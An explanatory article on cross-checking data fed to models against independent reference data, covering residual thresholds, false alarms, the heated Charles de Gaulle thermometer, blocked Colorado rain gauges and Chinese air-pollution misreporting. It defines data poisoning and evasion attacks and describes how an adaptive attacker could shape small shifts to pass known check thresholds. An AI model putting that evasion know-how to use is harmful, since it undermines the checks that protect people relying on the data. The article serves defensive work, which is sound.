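# Detecting tampered model inputs by comparing them with public reference data

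## How comparison with reference data can reveal tampering

A cross-check looks for errors or tampering by comparing data with data that somebody else collected on the same or a related quantity. Weather services do this when they compare a thermometer's readings with those of nearby thermometers. Cross-checks matter for AI systems because they often act on data that their operators did not gather, such as sensor readings, official statistics, position reports from aircraft and ships, and web pages. A model's data stream is the readings, records or documents it receives in training or in use. The reference data is the separately collected material that the data stream is compared with.

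The method depends on it being easier to alter one record than to alter every record of the same thing. Someone who wants to record a false temperature needs to tamper with only one thermometer. To get the false value past a cross-check, they must also tamper with the neighbouring thermometers or keep the error within the normal differences between instruments.

### From the sensor to the model

An air temperature reading passes through several steps before a model uses it, and someone can tamper with it at any of them. A thermometer in a shelter responds to the air around it, and a logger converts the response into a number. The number goes to a collecting centre, which stores it in a database. One copy then goes into that night's forecast model and another into an archive, from which somebody will later compile training data. A person can warm the air around the thermometer (this happened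 in Paris), change the logger's calibration, alter the message on its way to the centre, edit the database or replace the archived file.

Some defences work at only some of these steps. A provenance check tests where data came from and whether it has changed since, but not whether the data is true. If the logger signs each reading cryptographically, a later edit to the message or the database breaks the signature. The signature does not help against warm air, because the logger signs a false temperature and the signature stays valid. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends signatures, file hashes and an append-only log of changes for the data behind AI systems. It also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, but quotes the caveat that these records alone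 do not let anyone determine whether the content is true.

A cross-check tests whether the value fits what others measured. It can expose a change at any step of the path, so long as the comparison comes after the change. (A check at the collecting centre does nothing about a file that someone swaps in the archive a year later.)

Attacks also differ in whether they reach the model before or after it has finished training. Data poisoning alters the data on which a model trains, or the documents it retrieves when it answers, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Input tampering alters only what the trained model receives in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. In one kind of deployment attack, which NIST calls evasion, the attacker changes the model's prediction by altering an input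 so slightly that it still resembles the original. Supplying a plainly false temperature is also input tampering, but in that case the model can work correctly and still produce a wrong forecast because its input is false.

The reading in the example can distort tonight's forecast and then, if it is archived and used for training, next year's model. The practical difference for the defender is mostly time, since there may be weeks to check a training set but only minutes to check a live input.

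### Checks that use no outside data

Much routine screening uses no reference data. *Quality Control Methods for the North Carolina Environment and Climate Observing Network* (2021) describes four automatic checks that the state's climate office runs on its weather stations twice an hour. The range check tests whether a value is within set limits, and the trend check tests whether it changes believably over time. Both need only the station's own readings. The intersensor check compares instruments with each other, and the "buddy check" compares a station with its neighbours.

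Range and trend checks are simple forms of anomaly detection, which flags data that looks unusual compared with a model of normal data. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Picket*, used a much more elaborate form. They trained a neural network to fill in hidden entries in a table from the other entries in the same row, and used its errors early in training to identify suspect rows. The method doesn't need clean data to start from, but it assumes that less than half of the rows are corrupted. Across several kinds of corruption, some of them adversarial, it scored close to 80 or higher on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. According to the paper, most standard methods for finding outliers are not effective against an adversary.

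Without an outside reference, anomaly detection can only find values that look unusual. If an attacker reports 14 °C on a spring day when the true temperature is 11 °C, and either would be normal, nothing in the series looks unusual. Comparing the report with a nearby thermometer that reads 11 °C shows that it is false.

### The residual and its threshold

A cross-check is based on the residual, which is the reported value minus the value expected from the reference. The expected value can be just a neighbouring station's reading plus the usual offset between the two places. If a hilltop station normally runs 2 °C colder than the valley station, and the valley reports 12 °C, the expected hilltop value is 10 °C, and a report of 11 °C leaves a residual of +1 °C. In other systems, the expected value comes from an average of many references or from a physical model.

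Honest data leaves residuals too. Both instruments make errors, and on top of that the two sources seldom measure quite the same thing. The stations stand in two places, or they took their readings at two different hours; with statistics, two offices may use one word for two definitions. If these contributions are independent of each other, their variances add up:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ_d²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two instruments' errors, and σ_d is that of the real difference around its usual value. Suppose each thermometer has an error of 0.3 °C and the real difference between the sites varies by 0.9 °C. The residual then has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81), or about 1 °C. Nearly all of that comes from the weather, and perfect thermometers would reduce it only to 0.9 °C. To sharpen the check, it therefore makes sense to look for a closer station before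 buying better instruments.

The threshold is the size of residual above which the check raises an alarm. Immler and colleagues (2010), in *Upper-Air Reference Measurements*, set out the usual test for a network that measures the atmosphere with balloons and other instruments. Two independent measurements m₁ and m₂ of the same quantity, with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, disagree at level k if

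|m₁ − m₂| > k √(u₁² + u₂²)

With normally distributed errors, chance alone produces a disagreement in 32% of comparisons at k = 1, in 4.5% at k = 2 and in 0.27% at k = 3. If far more than 4.5% of comparisons of untampered data fail at k = 2, somebody has overlooked a systematic error or set the uncertainties too small. Immler and colleagues hold that no meaningful comparison is possible if neither measurement has a stated uncertainty. Their formula assumes that both measurements are of the same quantity, so it has no term for the real difference between two sites. They acknowledge that a balloon never takes its profile at the same time and place as the ground or satellite instrument it is compared with.

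A low threshold finds more tampering but also raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of untampered data that the check flags. Three standard deviations is a common choice, but the instructor in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on manufacturing says there is nothing special about it. A factory should set wider limits if false alarms are expensive and a few bad parts are cheap. By the same reasoning, a model that controls something dangerous may well need narrower limits.

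### Two weather stations

Suppose the residual between two stations has a standard deviation of 1 °C, as in the calculation above, and the alarm goes off at 3 °C. If somebody warms one thermometer by 5 °C, the residual jumps by five standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a jump that large less than once in a million readings, and the check will almost certainly flag the first false value.

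Suppose the same person instead warms it by only 0.5 °C every day. This shift is half a standard deviation and raises the chance of an alarm on any single reading from 0.27% to about 0.6%, which is too small a change to notice in practice. Averaging many readings makes the shift detectable. The mean of n independent residuals has a standard error of 1/√n °C, so after 100 days the standard error is 0.1 °C, and a mean residual of 0.5 °C is five standard errors from zero, as clear as the 5 °C jump was on the first day. In general, a steady shift of size δ reaches k standard errors after about (kσ/δ)² readings. For k = 3, this takes 36 days for a shift of 0.5 °C and 900 days for a shift of 0.1 °C.

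The calculation assumes, among other things, that the days are independent. This is easy to get wrong because weather often persists from one day to the next. If each day's residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, then in the simplest model of persistence, 100 days carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the shift drops to 2.9 standard errors. In the extreme case, when one systematic effect dominates all the readings, Immler and colleagues note that averaging does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

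The other assumption is that the operator knows the normal offset between the stations and that the offset stays constant. If the operator estimated it from 100 earlier days, that estimate also has an error of 0.1 °C, and the shift is then 3.5 standard errors rather than the 5 given by the simple calculation. If a new car park has since warmed the valley station, the shift may not be due to tampering. If the tampering began before anyone measured the offset, the measured offset already includes its effect, and averaging over more days will not reveal it.

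Båserud and Lussana (2021), in *A spatial consistency test for the quality control of meteorological observations*, tried something close to this example on real data. They took hourly temperatures from well-kept Norwegian stations in February 2020, when official quality control had found no bad readings there, and added errors of between 0.1 and 5 °C to about a tenth of the stations each hour. Then they compared every station with its neighbours, most of which were private weather stations. At the lowest of four thresholds, the test caught nearly all of the 5 °C errors. It caught almost none of the 0.1 and 0.5 °C errors at any threshold, partly because it was deliberately set to tolerate deviations of up to 1 °C between good stations. The test also checks each hour separately, so it does not benefit from averaging over time.

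The neighbour test had more mixed results on genuine errors. It caught about 50 of the 75 temperature readings that official quality control had marked as bad in 2020. Some of those it missed came from Bergen, where readings had frozen at one value and human controllers later corrected them by 0.1 to 0.3 °C. A check for steps, dips and frozen values had caught those, and this kind of check can work from the station's own record.

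An adaptive attacker, who knows the check and shapes the tampering to pass it, will choose a small, steady shift over a large, sudden one. The details of the check are often public. In the MetObs toolkit, which is software for weather data, the *metobs_toolkit.dataset.Dataset.buddy_check* function has a default threshold of 3.1 standard deviations and treats any standard deviation below 1.0 as 1.0. Anyone who reads the documentation can work out that a temperature 3 °C from the neighbours' average will pass at these settings, however closely the neighbours agree.

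### Ten thousand stations

For factory control charts, Maghsoodloo gives a false alarm rate of 0.27%, or 27 in 10,000 samples, if the data are roughly normal. A network of 10,000 stations takes 10,000 samples every hour, so an alarm set at three standard deviations produces about 27 false alarms an hour, or about 650 a day, even without tampering. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold for normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

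| Threshold | False alarms per hour, 10,000 stations | Chance of catching a 0.5 °C change in one reading | Chance of catching a 3 °C change | Chance of catching a 5 °C change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 455 | 7% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 3 °C | 27 | 0.6% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 °C | 0.6 | 0.02% | 16% | 84% |

At a threshold of 4 °C, false alarms nearly vanish, but the test also loses most of its chance of detecting a 3 °C change. Real residuals also tend to have more extreme values than the normal distribution allows, so real false alarm rates would be higher than those in the false alarm column. In the Norwegian trial, the test flagged 3% of good readings at its lowest threshold and under 1% at the others. With 10,000 stations, a 3% rate would produce 300 false alarms an hour.

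Either a person has to review these alarms or a rule has to discard them. MET Norway (2021) describes the usual division of labour, in which programs screen most observations and experts judge the important and contested ones. If one station in the network is tampered with for a single hour in a day, the experts have to search about 650 alarms to find the real one. If errors were independent from hour to hour, requiring an alarm to last two hours would cut the 27 false alarms an hour to fewer than one every ten hours. In practice the gain is smaller, because fog can sit over one station all morning.

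### Four conditions for a useful cross-check

The first condition is that the reference is independent of the stream. Whoever alters the stream must not be able to alter the reference too, and the two must not share a source or the same errors. Neighbouring stations that all report to one database can help expose someone who heats one station's thermometer, but not someone who has the database password. Shared errors are harder to notice, since two thermometers of the same make that both read high in strong sun will agree even though both are wrong. For data from the open web, NSA suggests that a developer might trust a pairing of image and caption only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This works only to the extent that the sites did not copy from one another.

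The reference data must also overlap with what the stream measures, in place, time and definition. Båserud and Lussana had to exclude two stations from their evaluation, one on Svalbard and one at Vardø in the far north-east, because the stations had too few neighbours. The test also did better at city stations, which had many neighbours, than at rural ones. For hourly rainfall, it scored close to zero on a measure that credits only hits beyond chance. Rain can fall on one gauge and miss the next, so nearby gauges are a much weaker check on rainfall than nearby thermometers are on temperature.

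The spread of the residual must be small compared with the smallest tampering that would do harm. If a change of 0.5 °C is enough to alter a decision, a single residual with a spread of 1 °C can't reliably reveal it.

Finally, the reference data must be available before the model uses the input. A mean over 100 days is a good test for an archive that will be used to train a model next year, but it can't reveal tampering in time for tonight's forecast.

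Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Averaging improves precision but takes time. A closer station overlaps better, but one person can more easily reach both stations, and a local disturbance is more likely to affect both. The MetObs toolkit can exclude neighbours within a chosen distance, but by default it excludes none.

### Which source is wrong, and why

The residual, the station's reading minus the reference value, is 5 °C whether the station reads 5 °C too high or the reference reads 5 °C too low. With only these two sources, an analyst cannot tell from the data which one is wrong.

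Comparing three or more sources can show which one is wrong. Climatologists do this with old temperature records, where moving a station or replacing its thermometer causes a sudden jump unrelated to climate. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, automated the search for the station at fault. Their program pairs each station with well-correlated neighbours, about 40 of them where the network allows, and subtracts one series from the other. When the difference shows a lasting shift, the program provisionally blames both stations, then counts how often each is blamed. If A−B and A−C both jump in March 1974 while B−C stays level, A is blamed twice and B and C once each, so the program attributes the jump to A. The more common practice was to average the neighbours into a single reference series. Menne and Williams object that an undocumented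 jump in any one neighbour gets into the average, and the analyst may then blame the station under test. In their simulations, the pairwise method gave fewer false alarms.

This kind of counting assumes that most of the neighbours did not shift together. If an attacker changes the readings of most of a station's neighbours by the same amount on the same day, that station will appear to have been tampered with, even though its own readings are unaltered.

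Even when it is certain which station's readings shifted, the cause may still be unknown. Menne and Williams list several innocent causes, including relocation, replacement and recalibration for sudden shifts, and new buildings or changed land use for slow ones. NSA offers a rule of thumb for AI systems: gradual change is more likely to be data drift, in which a model's inputs naturally diverge from the data it was trained on, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is probably right for careless attackers, but closing an investigation on that basis is risky. The rule would attribute a half-degree shift that an attacker introduced gradually to drift, and a sudden shift from moving a station to an attack. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the data, such as maintenance logs, access records or a site visit.

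## A heated thermometer in Paris and blocked rain gauges in Colorado

In April 2026 someone appears to have warmed a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, outside Paris, by 4 or 5 °C for a few minutes on two evenings. In 2016 and 2017 three ranchers and a farmhand kept rain out of official gauges in southeastern Colorado and western Kansas. In both cases money depended on whether an official reading crossed a fixed value, and other instruments gave different readings. The Colorado case ended in guilty pleas, while the Paris tampering is still only suspected.

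### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket, an American betting site, takes bets on events such as the day's highest temperature in Paris. In early April it settled those bets using readings from a single station that the national weather service, Météo-France, runs at the airport. According to Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d'un scandale crypto*, a contract trades at about 20 cents if bettors think the event has a 20% chance, and at close to a dollar once it is almost certain. By evening the warmest part of the day is usually over, so a bet on a higher maximum costs very little.

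On the evening of 6 April, the airport thermometer rose by about 4 °C in 12 minutes, while the stations around the airport stayed near 18 °C. The reading fell back five minutes later, according to Clubic (2026). Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports a peak of 22.5 °C, citing the French broadcaster BFMTV.

The jump on 15 April was larger. Bloomberg's journalists, who had the station's data, reported in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* that the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then climbed from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. No neighbouring station recorded a similar change on either evening, according to Ta Nea.

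The drop in humidity helps narrow down the cause. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air, so heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity. Heating it from 16.9 to 21.9 °C lowers the figure by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. A fault in the thermometer's electronics would probably not have changed the humidity reading. So the air around the instruments most likely got warmer, and since this happened at only one station, a heater is a better explanation than the weather. Two meteorologists, Ruben Hallali and Paul Marquis, reached the same conclusion. Weather enthusiasts and bettors suggested a cordless hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed that any device was used.

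The thermometer would have been easy to reach. Clubic describes a one-metre-high fence beside a public road, with no camera pointing at the station. Someone has since put a small padlock on the instrument shelter.

Reports differ on the times, temperatures and winnings. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) takes its figures from BFMTV. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța* repeats reporting from the New York Times, and its temperatures were converted from whole degrees Fahrenheit. Euronews (2026) dates the second jump to 19 April, which is probably a mistake, because that is the day Polymarket changed stations.

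| Report | First evening (6 April) | Second evening (15 April) | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | Rise of 4 °C | 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes | Over $21,000 for one trader on 15 April |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 22 °C at about 19:00 | 22 °C | $14,000 and $20,000 |
| Antena 3 | 17.8 to 21.1 °C at 19:00 | 16.1 °C at 21:00, 22.2 °C at 21:30 | Thousands of dollars for some bettors |
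| Clubic | Rise of 4 °C in 12 minutes, at about 18:30 | 22 °C | $16,500 and $20,000 |
| Euronews | Rise of 4 °C in 12 minutes | Gives 19 April as the date | Almost €30,000 on 6 April |

According to press accounts, people outside Météo-France noticed the jumps first. Members of Infoclimat, an association of French weather enthusiasts, flagged both. Hallali, who runs the weather data firm HD Rain, reported them too. His firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather at the airport meets specified conditions, and he had set his phone to alert him to extreme changes in temperature.

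Météo-France's technicians then examined the data and inspected the station. The agency filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data processing system, an offence that carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Its statement to DL News cited the sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but the agency has not said publicly what those findings were. In late April, Clubic reported no arrests, and no outcome of the investigation appears to have become public since.

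All of this came too late to affect the bets, and Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. On 19 April it moved its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport, without a public announcement. Le Bourget is about 9 km from the old station at Charles de Gaulle, according to the coordinates in Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026) for each station. It is also 59 metres lower, which would typically make it about 0.4 °C warmer. Polymarket could have checked the two stations against each other, but it replaced one with the other. Clubic quotes Aakash Gupta, an analyst of prediction markets, who objected that the new station is just as exposed as the old one.

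Kalshi, a rival site, has also changed its source. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that from 14 August, Kalshi's contract on New York's daily high settles on data from The Weather Company, a private firm, instead of the US National Weather Service. How much this helps against someone heating a thermometer depends on whether the company's figure for New York comes from one thermometer or many.

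In July the French gambling regulator had internet providers block Polymarket. *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (24matins, 2026) reports that the company is contesting the block in court. The case is about whether Polymarket's business is legal in France, so it will not settle whether anyone heated the thermometer.

### Storms on the radar and no rain in the gauges

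The official stations in southeastern Colorado and western Kansas measure rain with tipping buckets. A funnel leads the water into one side of a small seesaw, which tips after each hundredth of an inch of rain and closes an electrical circuit, sending one signal. If someone plugs the funnel, the gauge sends no signals, just like a working gauge in dry weather.

In the winter of 2016–17, staff at the National Weather Service office in Pueblo, Colorado, watched storms pass over stations that often recorded nothing. Jennifer Stark, who led the office, says in AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* that the precipitation data "made no sense to us". Radar detects rain from the echoes of radio pulses, so plugging a rain gauge's funnel doesn't affect its readings.

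Meanwhile, technicians were finding the physical evidence. The Colorado Sun and AgWeb give the dates:

- 1 January 2017: cut signal wires at Syracuse, Kansas
- 22 February: cut wires at Coolidge, 15 miles to the west
- 21 March: a hole in the brass rain collector at La Junta, Colorado
- 28 March: a hole in the gauge at Ordway, Colorado, and silicone in the funnel at Syracuse
- 29 March: silicone in the funnel at Coolidge, and a cake pan over the gauge at Springfield, Colorado

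More than a dozen repair reports followed through April. The group damaged or blocked at least 16 stations and caused about $11,000 of damage. Even so, Stark and her staff at first suspected equipment faults. She told The Colorado Sun that tampering had not occurred to them, and that she had never seen another case in 31 years at the service.

The insurance investigators could explain why someone would block the gauges, which the weather office could not. A federal programme insures farmers against low rainfall on pasture and forage land. It divides the region into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four weather stations. The farmer chooses a two-month period and a trigger, such as 80% of normal rainfall. If the measured rainfall is at or below the trigger, the policy pays, regardless of how well the grass has grown.

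The Agriculture Department's Risk Management Agency, which oversees crop insurance, had noticed payouts far above past levels, particularly in Baca County, Colorado. Shawn Dionida, a special agent in the department's inspector general's office, analysed the records and found both the rainfall and the payouts anomalous. Department investigators contacted the weather office in early 2017, according to The Colorado Sun, and the two sides compared findings.

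The rancher Patrick Esch still received six insurance payments totalling $2.9 million between 23 and 28 June 2017. Prosecutors put the false claims of Esch, his fellow rancher Ed Dean Jagers and Jagers's son Trey at $3.13 million in total. Investigators could not treat everyone who had received a suspicious payout as a suspect, because neighbours with a policy in the same square might have unknowingly profited from the false drought.

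Insiders supplied the remaining details. Trey Jagers told investigators that he had gone back for his cake pan after the storm, found it gone and assumed that someone had noticed. Mark Fox, a farmhand who had punched holes in gauges for Esch, extorted money from him for years and also went to the government as a whistleblower.

How long the scheme ran is uncertain. The charges centred on 2016 and 2017, but Fox said it had been running since at least 2010 (AgWeb gives 2011), and at one point he claimed it went back to 2001. He is a poor witness, since one of the prosecutors described him as mixing truth with falsehoods. The government also looked into the years before and after 2016–17 but ran into statutes of limitations.

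Esch and the elder Jagers pleaded guilty. They agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the civil claims and $3.1 million in criminal restitution. The Commerce Department OIG's *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024) gives the total as over $6.5 million. In 2024 Esch served two months in prison and the elder Jagers served six months, the last part in a halfway house. Trey Jagers received three years' probation. Fox had died in 2023 after escaping from jail, and his estate received $500,000 as the whistleblower's share.

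### Routine station checks applied to the two cases

Weather services commonly check whether a station's reading is within a set range, how fast it has changed and how it compares with readings from neighbouring stations. North Carolina's climate office uses all three checks. Météo-France has not said which automatic checks it ran on the airport readings or whether any raised an alarm, but what each kind of check would do can be roughly estimated.

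A simple way to set the limits of a range check is to use the station's own records. The highest April temperature at Charles de Gaulle since 1974 is 28.6 °C, according to Météo-France. A check with that limit would accept a reading of 22 °C. On an evening when the true temperature is 18 °C, someone could add 10 °C without raising an alarm. A range check can't detect a blocked rain gauge, because zero is always a possible value for rainfall.

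A check on the rate of change does better in Paris. With a limit of 3 °C in 12 minutes, it would flag both jumps. But it would miss an attacker who raised the reading steadily by 5 °C over two hours, which is only 0.5 °C every 12 minutes. In Colorado it would miss the blocked gauges, because their readings stay flat.

To compare a station with its neighbours, a program selects the stations within some distance, adjusts their temperatures for differences in height, and calculates their average and spread. By default, the MetObs toolkit allows the station's temperature to differ from that average by up to 3.1 times the spread or 3.1 °C, whichever is larger.

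On 6 April the neighbouring stations read near 18 °C and the airport reached about 22 °C, a residual of 4 °C. If the neighbouring stations' readings were close together, the limit would be 3.1 °C and the program would raise an alarm. If their spread was 1.5 °C, the limit would be 4.65 °C and the airport reading would pass. The 5 °C rise on 15 April would exceed either limit, provided the neighbouring stations were about as cool as the airport had been before the jump.

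In the Norwegian trial, the threshold that caught nearly all of the 5 °C errors also flagged about 3% of good readings. At that rate, a betting site that settles a contract using hourly readings from one station would get less than one false alarm a day, and a person could easily check each one before the site paid anyone.

Neighbouring gauges are a weak check on rain, and they were weaker still in Colorado and Kansas because the group blocked gauges close to each other. Syracuse and Coolidge are 15 miles apart, and both had silicone in their funnels by 29 March. Two plugged gauges give the same reading, so comparing them would have supported the false drought. Radar was a good reference because the group could not tamper with it.

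### Fixed values and small changes

The Paris jumps were easy to see partly because they came so late in the day. On 15 April the true maximum was apparently 18.8 °C, and the air had cooled to 16.9 °C before the jump. By then, a new maximum required a rise of about 2 °C, and the reading rose by 5 °C. During the afternoon peak, an extra 0.2 °C would have brought the reading to 19.0 °C, which would have been enough to win a bet that the day would reach 19 °C.

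No routine check would detect a change of 0.2 °C, since the Norwegian test missed nearly all errors of even 0.5 °C. Averaging over many days would not help either, because the attacker needs to tamper only once.

Opportunities for such a small change are common. Suppose the bets are settled in whole degrees and the true maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere between one whole degree and the next. A rise of δ degrees (δ < 1) then pushes the maximum to or past the next whole degree with probability δ, so a rise of 0.3 °C does this on 30% of days. The attacker can also watch the live readings and act only on days when the temperature peaks just below a whole degree.

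Ta Nea reports that Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain records, found a trader who had bought shares shortly before the second jump and made 180 times the stake. A share that pays $1, or 180 times its price, costs about 0.6 cents. If this was the trader who won $21,000 that day, the stake was about $120.

When the thermometer already reads 18.8 °C in mid-afternoon, other bettors can see how close it is to 19 °C. Suppose they price the 19 °C contract at 40 cents. To win $21,000, the attacker now has to buy 35,000 shares for $14,000. An attacker who changes the temperature only slightly therefore has to place a large bet, which may stand out in the betting records. Even the Paris bets left a trace, since The Straits Times reported that total betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for Paris in April.

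Settling on the daily maximum is part of the weakness, because one brief reading can determine it. Heating a thermometer by 5 °C for 20 minutes can raise the day's maximum by several degrees but raises the mean by only 0.07 °C. Using the median of several stations would force an attacker to heat thermometers at more than one station. Switching to the mean or the median would still leave a fixed threshold, and a small amount of heating could lift a mean that is just below it. A payment that rises gradually with the temperature would help more, because an extra 0.2 °C would then earn only a little more money.

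The rainfall policies had the same kind of trigger, but it took more work to reach. Suppose the index for a square is the simple average of four gauges (the real calculation may weight them differently) and the policy pays once the index falls to 80% of normal. In a normal season, an attacker who completely blocks one gauge lowers the index to 75%, and the policy pays. But the attacker has to keep rain out of the gauge during every storm for two months, and each visit is another chance to leave evidence behind, such as a cake pan.

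In a season that would have ended at 82% of normal, the attacker needs to remove less than 3% of the square's rain, which is about a tenth of what one gauge collects. A funnel that loses a tenth of its water could easily be mistaken for one with leaves in it. One of the prosecutors told AgWeb that Jagers said the idea came from local talk of a bird that had got into a rain gauge and lowered its readings.

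### The cases that nobody caught

The Paris and Colorado cases do not show how often comparison with outside data detects tampering, because calculating that rate would require the total number of cases, including those that nobody noticed.

The known cases can also give a false picture of what tampering usually looks like. If there were 10 large alterations and 100 small ones, and checks caught 90% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones, investigators would learn of nine large cases and five small ones. Most of the known cases would be large, although only about a tenth of all alterations were, and the overall detection rate would be 13%. These numbers are invented, but the real cases fit the pattern, since a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes and a cake pan over a rain gauge are both very conspicuous.

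Official statements that rain gauge fraud is rare are weak evidence. The Risk Management Agency told The Colorado Sun that its review of a sample of 2022 crop policies found no errors related to fraud. A review of paperwork could miss a partly blocked gauge, because the claims would match the official rainfall.

Researchers have to measure detection rates by planting errors of known size, as Båserud and Lussana did in Norway, and the rates apply only to errors like the planted ones. Båserud and Lussana planted errors that lasted an hour at a time at scattered stations. A trial that imitated the Colorado group would have to falsify several neighbouring gauges in the same storm.

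If Fox was right about 2010, the scheme ran for about six years before anyone in the weather service or the insurance programme connected the missing rain with the claims. The false readings from those years would still be in the climate archive. Stark told AgWeb that even the known tampering had permanently changed the country's climate record. Any forecasting model trained on the uncorrected record will treat the blocked storms as dry weather.

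## Official air-pollution and inflation figures compared with outside measurements

In China and Argentina, suspicion fell on the offices that published the figures, whereas the Colorado ranchers had tampered with gauges that belonged to someone else. Officials in those offices controlled every step from the instrument to the published number, so a useful reference had to come from outside. They also had little reason to create a sudden jump like the one at Charles de Gaulle, because officials who want a city's air to look cleaner or inflation to look lower gain most from a modest error in the same direction month after month.

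### Blue-sky days

In the 2000s, Chinese cities rated each day's air on an index from 0 to 500, and a day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day". Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) report in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* that a city with at least 85% blue-sky days got full marks for pollution control, and its leaders could improve their chances of promotion. Earlier researchers had found sharp breaks at 100 in the 2001 to 2010 data for about half of 86 cities. The breaks were larger on days with good visibility, when residents were less likely to notice the pollution.

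In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed its own air-quality monitor and began publishing the readings. Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies* describes an early comparison of these readings with official ratings by Steven Andrews, an American law graduate living in the city. Officials had rated the air "good" or "excellent" almost 80% of the time over two years, while the embassy's readings were "hazardous" more often than "good".

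Part of that gap came from definitions. The embassy measured only PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across), while the city's index covered PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres) and two gases until the end of 2012. The two sides also used different tables to convert concentrations into index values. Because US embassies and consulates are usually in the urban core and city stations are spread more widely, an embassy monitor would probably read somewhat higher even if both sides reported honestly. Three later studies therefore looked for patterns that location could not easily explain.

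### First digits in Beijing

Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, used the city's daily index values from 31 December 2007 to 18 March 2013. Up to the end of 2012, too many days fall at or just below 100 and surprisingly few fall just above. The irregularity disappears after that, and the embassy's data does not show it in either period.

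An innocent explanation is that the city really did clean the air, by ordering driving bans whenever a day was heading for slightly more than 100. Stoerk argues that the embassy monitor would then have recorded the same gap. But the correlation between the city's PM10 and the embassy's PM2.5 was 0.71, which weakens this argument because it is loose enough to blur a gap only a few points wide.

His main test uses Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many large collections of numbers. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is roughly

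log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and only 4.6% begin with 9. If an official changes a 105 to a 98, the data loses a leading 1 and gains a leading 9. Stoerk measured the misfit with the χ² statistic, which is the sum over all first digits of the squared difference between the observed and expected frequencies, divided by the expected frequency. In moving windows of 60 days, the official data fitted the law poorly until the end of 2012 and closely afterwards. The fit of the embassy data did not change.

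By a rough calculation from Benford's law, about 18 of 60 unaltered daily values should begin with 1 and about 3 with 9. If everything else matched the law exactly, officials would have to move seven of the 60 days (12%) from the low 100s to the 90s before a standard χ² test rejected the fit at the 5% level. Over the full five years to the end of 2012, they would have to move only 34 days (2%). An official could also change 105 to exactly 100, which counts as a blue-sky day and still begins with 1. The digit test would miss that change, but a count of days at each value would reveal it.

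The different locations matter little because Stoerk compared each series with Benford's law rather than with the other series. He used the embassy data only to check that the actual pattern of pollution had not changed in 2013.

Stoerk's test cannot detect a uniform bias, because numbers that follow Benford's law still follow it after they are all multiplied by 0.8. He acknowledges that the test would miss a shift of the whole distribution, but notes that the misreporting other researchers had found was of the kind it can detect. The test would also miss bias introduced by choosing where to measure. Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public* reports that Beijing shut its roadside stations before the Olympics and reopened them later. The city's average could be too low even if every number from the remaining stations was genuine.

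The evidence for Stoerk's end date is thin because only 11 weeks of his official data come after the change. Beijing also adopted a new index on 31 December 2012 that included PM2.5 for the first time, and the new formula may explain some of the improved fit. In the unpublished manuscript *An Investigation of the Quality of Air Data in Beijing*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2014) compared the second digits of 2013 and 2014 readings from 35 Beijing monitors with Benford's law. The embassy's data fitted closely, but data from a substantial number of the city's monitors did not.

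### Before and after automation

Until 2012, local environmental bureaus in China collected air-pollution readings and passed them to the central government without outside validation. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. China then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sends readings to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the change to estimate how much pollution the bureaus had been hiding.

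The researchers collected the exact date of monitoring automation for 123 cities with 654 stations. The cities switched in two waves, with deadlines on 1 January 2013 and 1 January 2014. The instruments and methods for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so untampered readings should have stayed at about the same level. Instead, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) at automation, which is 35% of the average afterwards. The increase lasted through the following year.

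Greenstone and colleagues used satellite measurements of haze as the reference. These record how much sunlight airborne particles block between the ground and space. Haze, temperature, rain, humidity and wind did not jump when the stations switched, and neither did the readings from the US consulates in five cities.

This design compares each station with itself, so differences in location are not a problem. The satellite only has to reveal a sudden change in the air, even if its PM10 level is wrong. Timing is a more serious worry, because cities could switch before the deadline and a bureau might have picked a clean season to hide the jump. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the increase was even larger, at 57 µg/m³. But both deadlines fell in midwinter, when Chinese air is at its worst, so the estimates depend on a good correction for season and weather.

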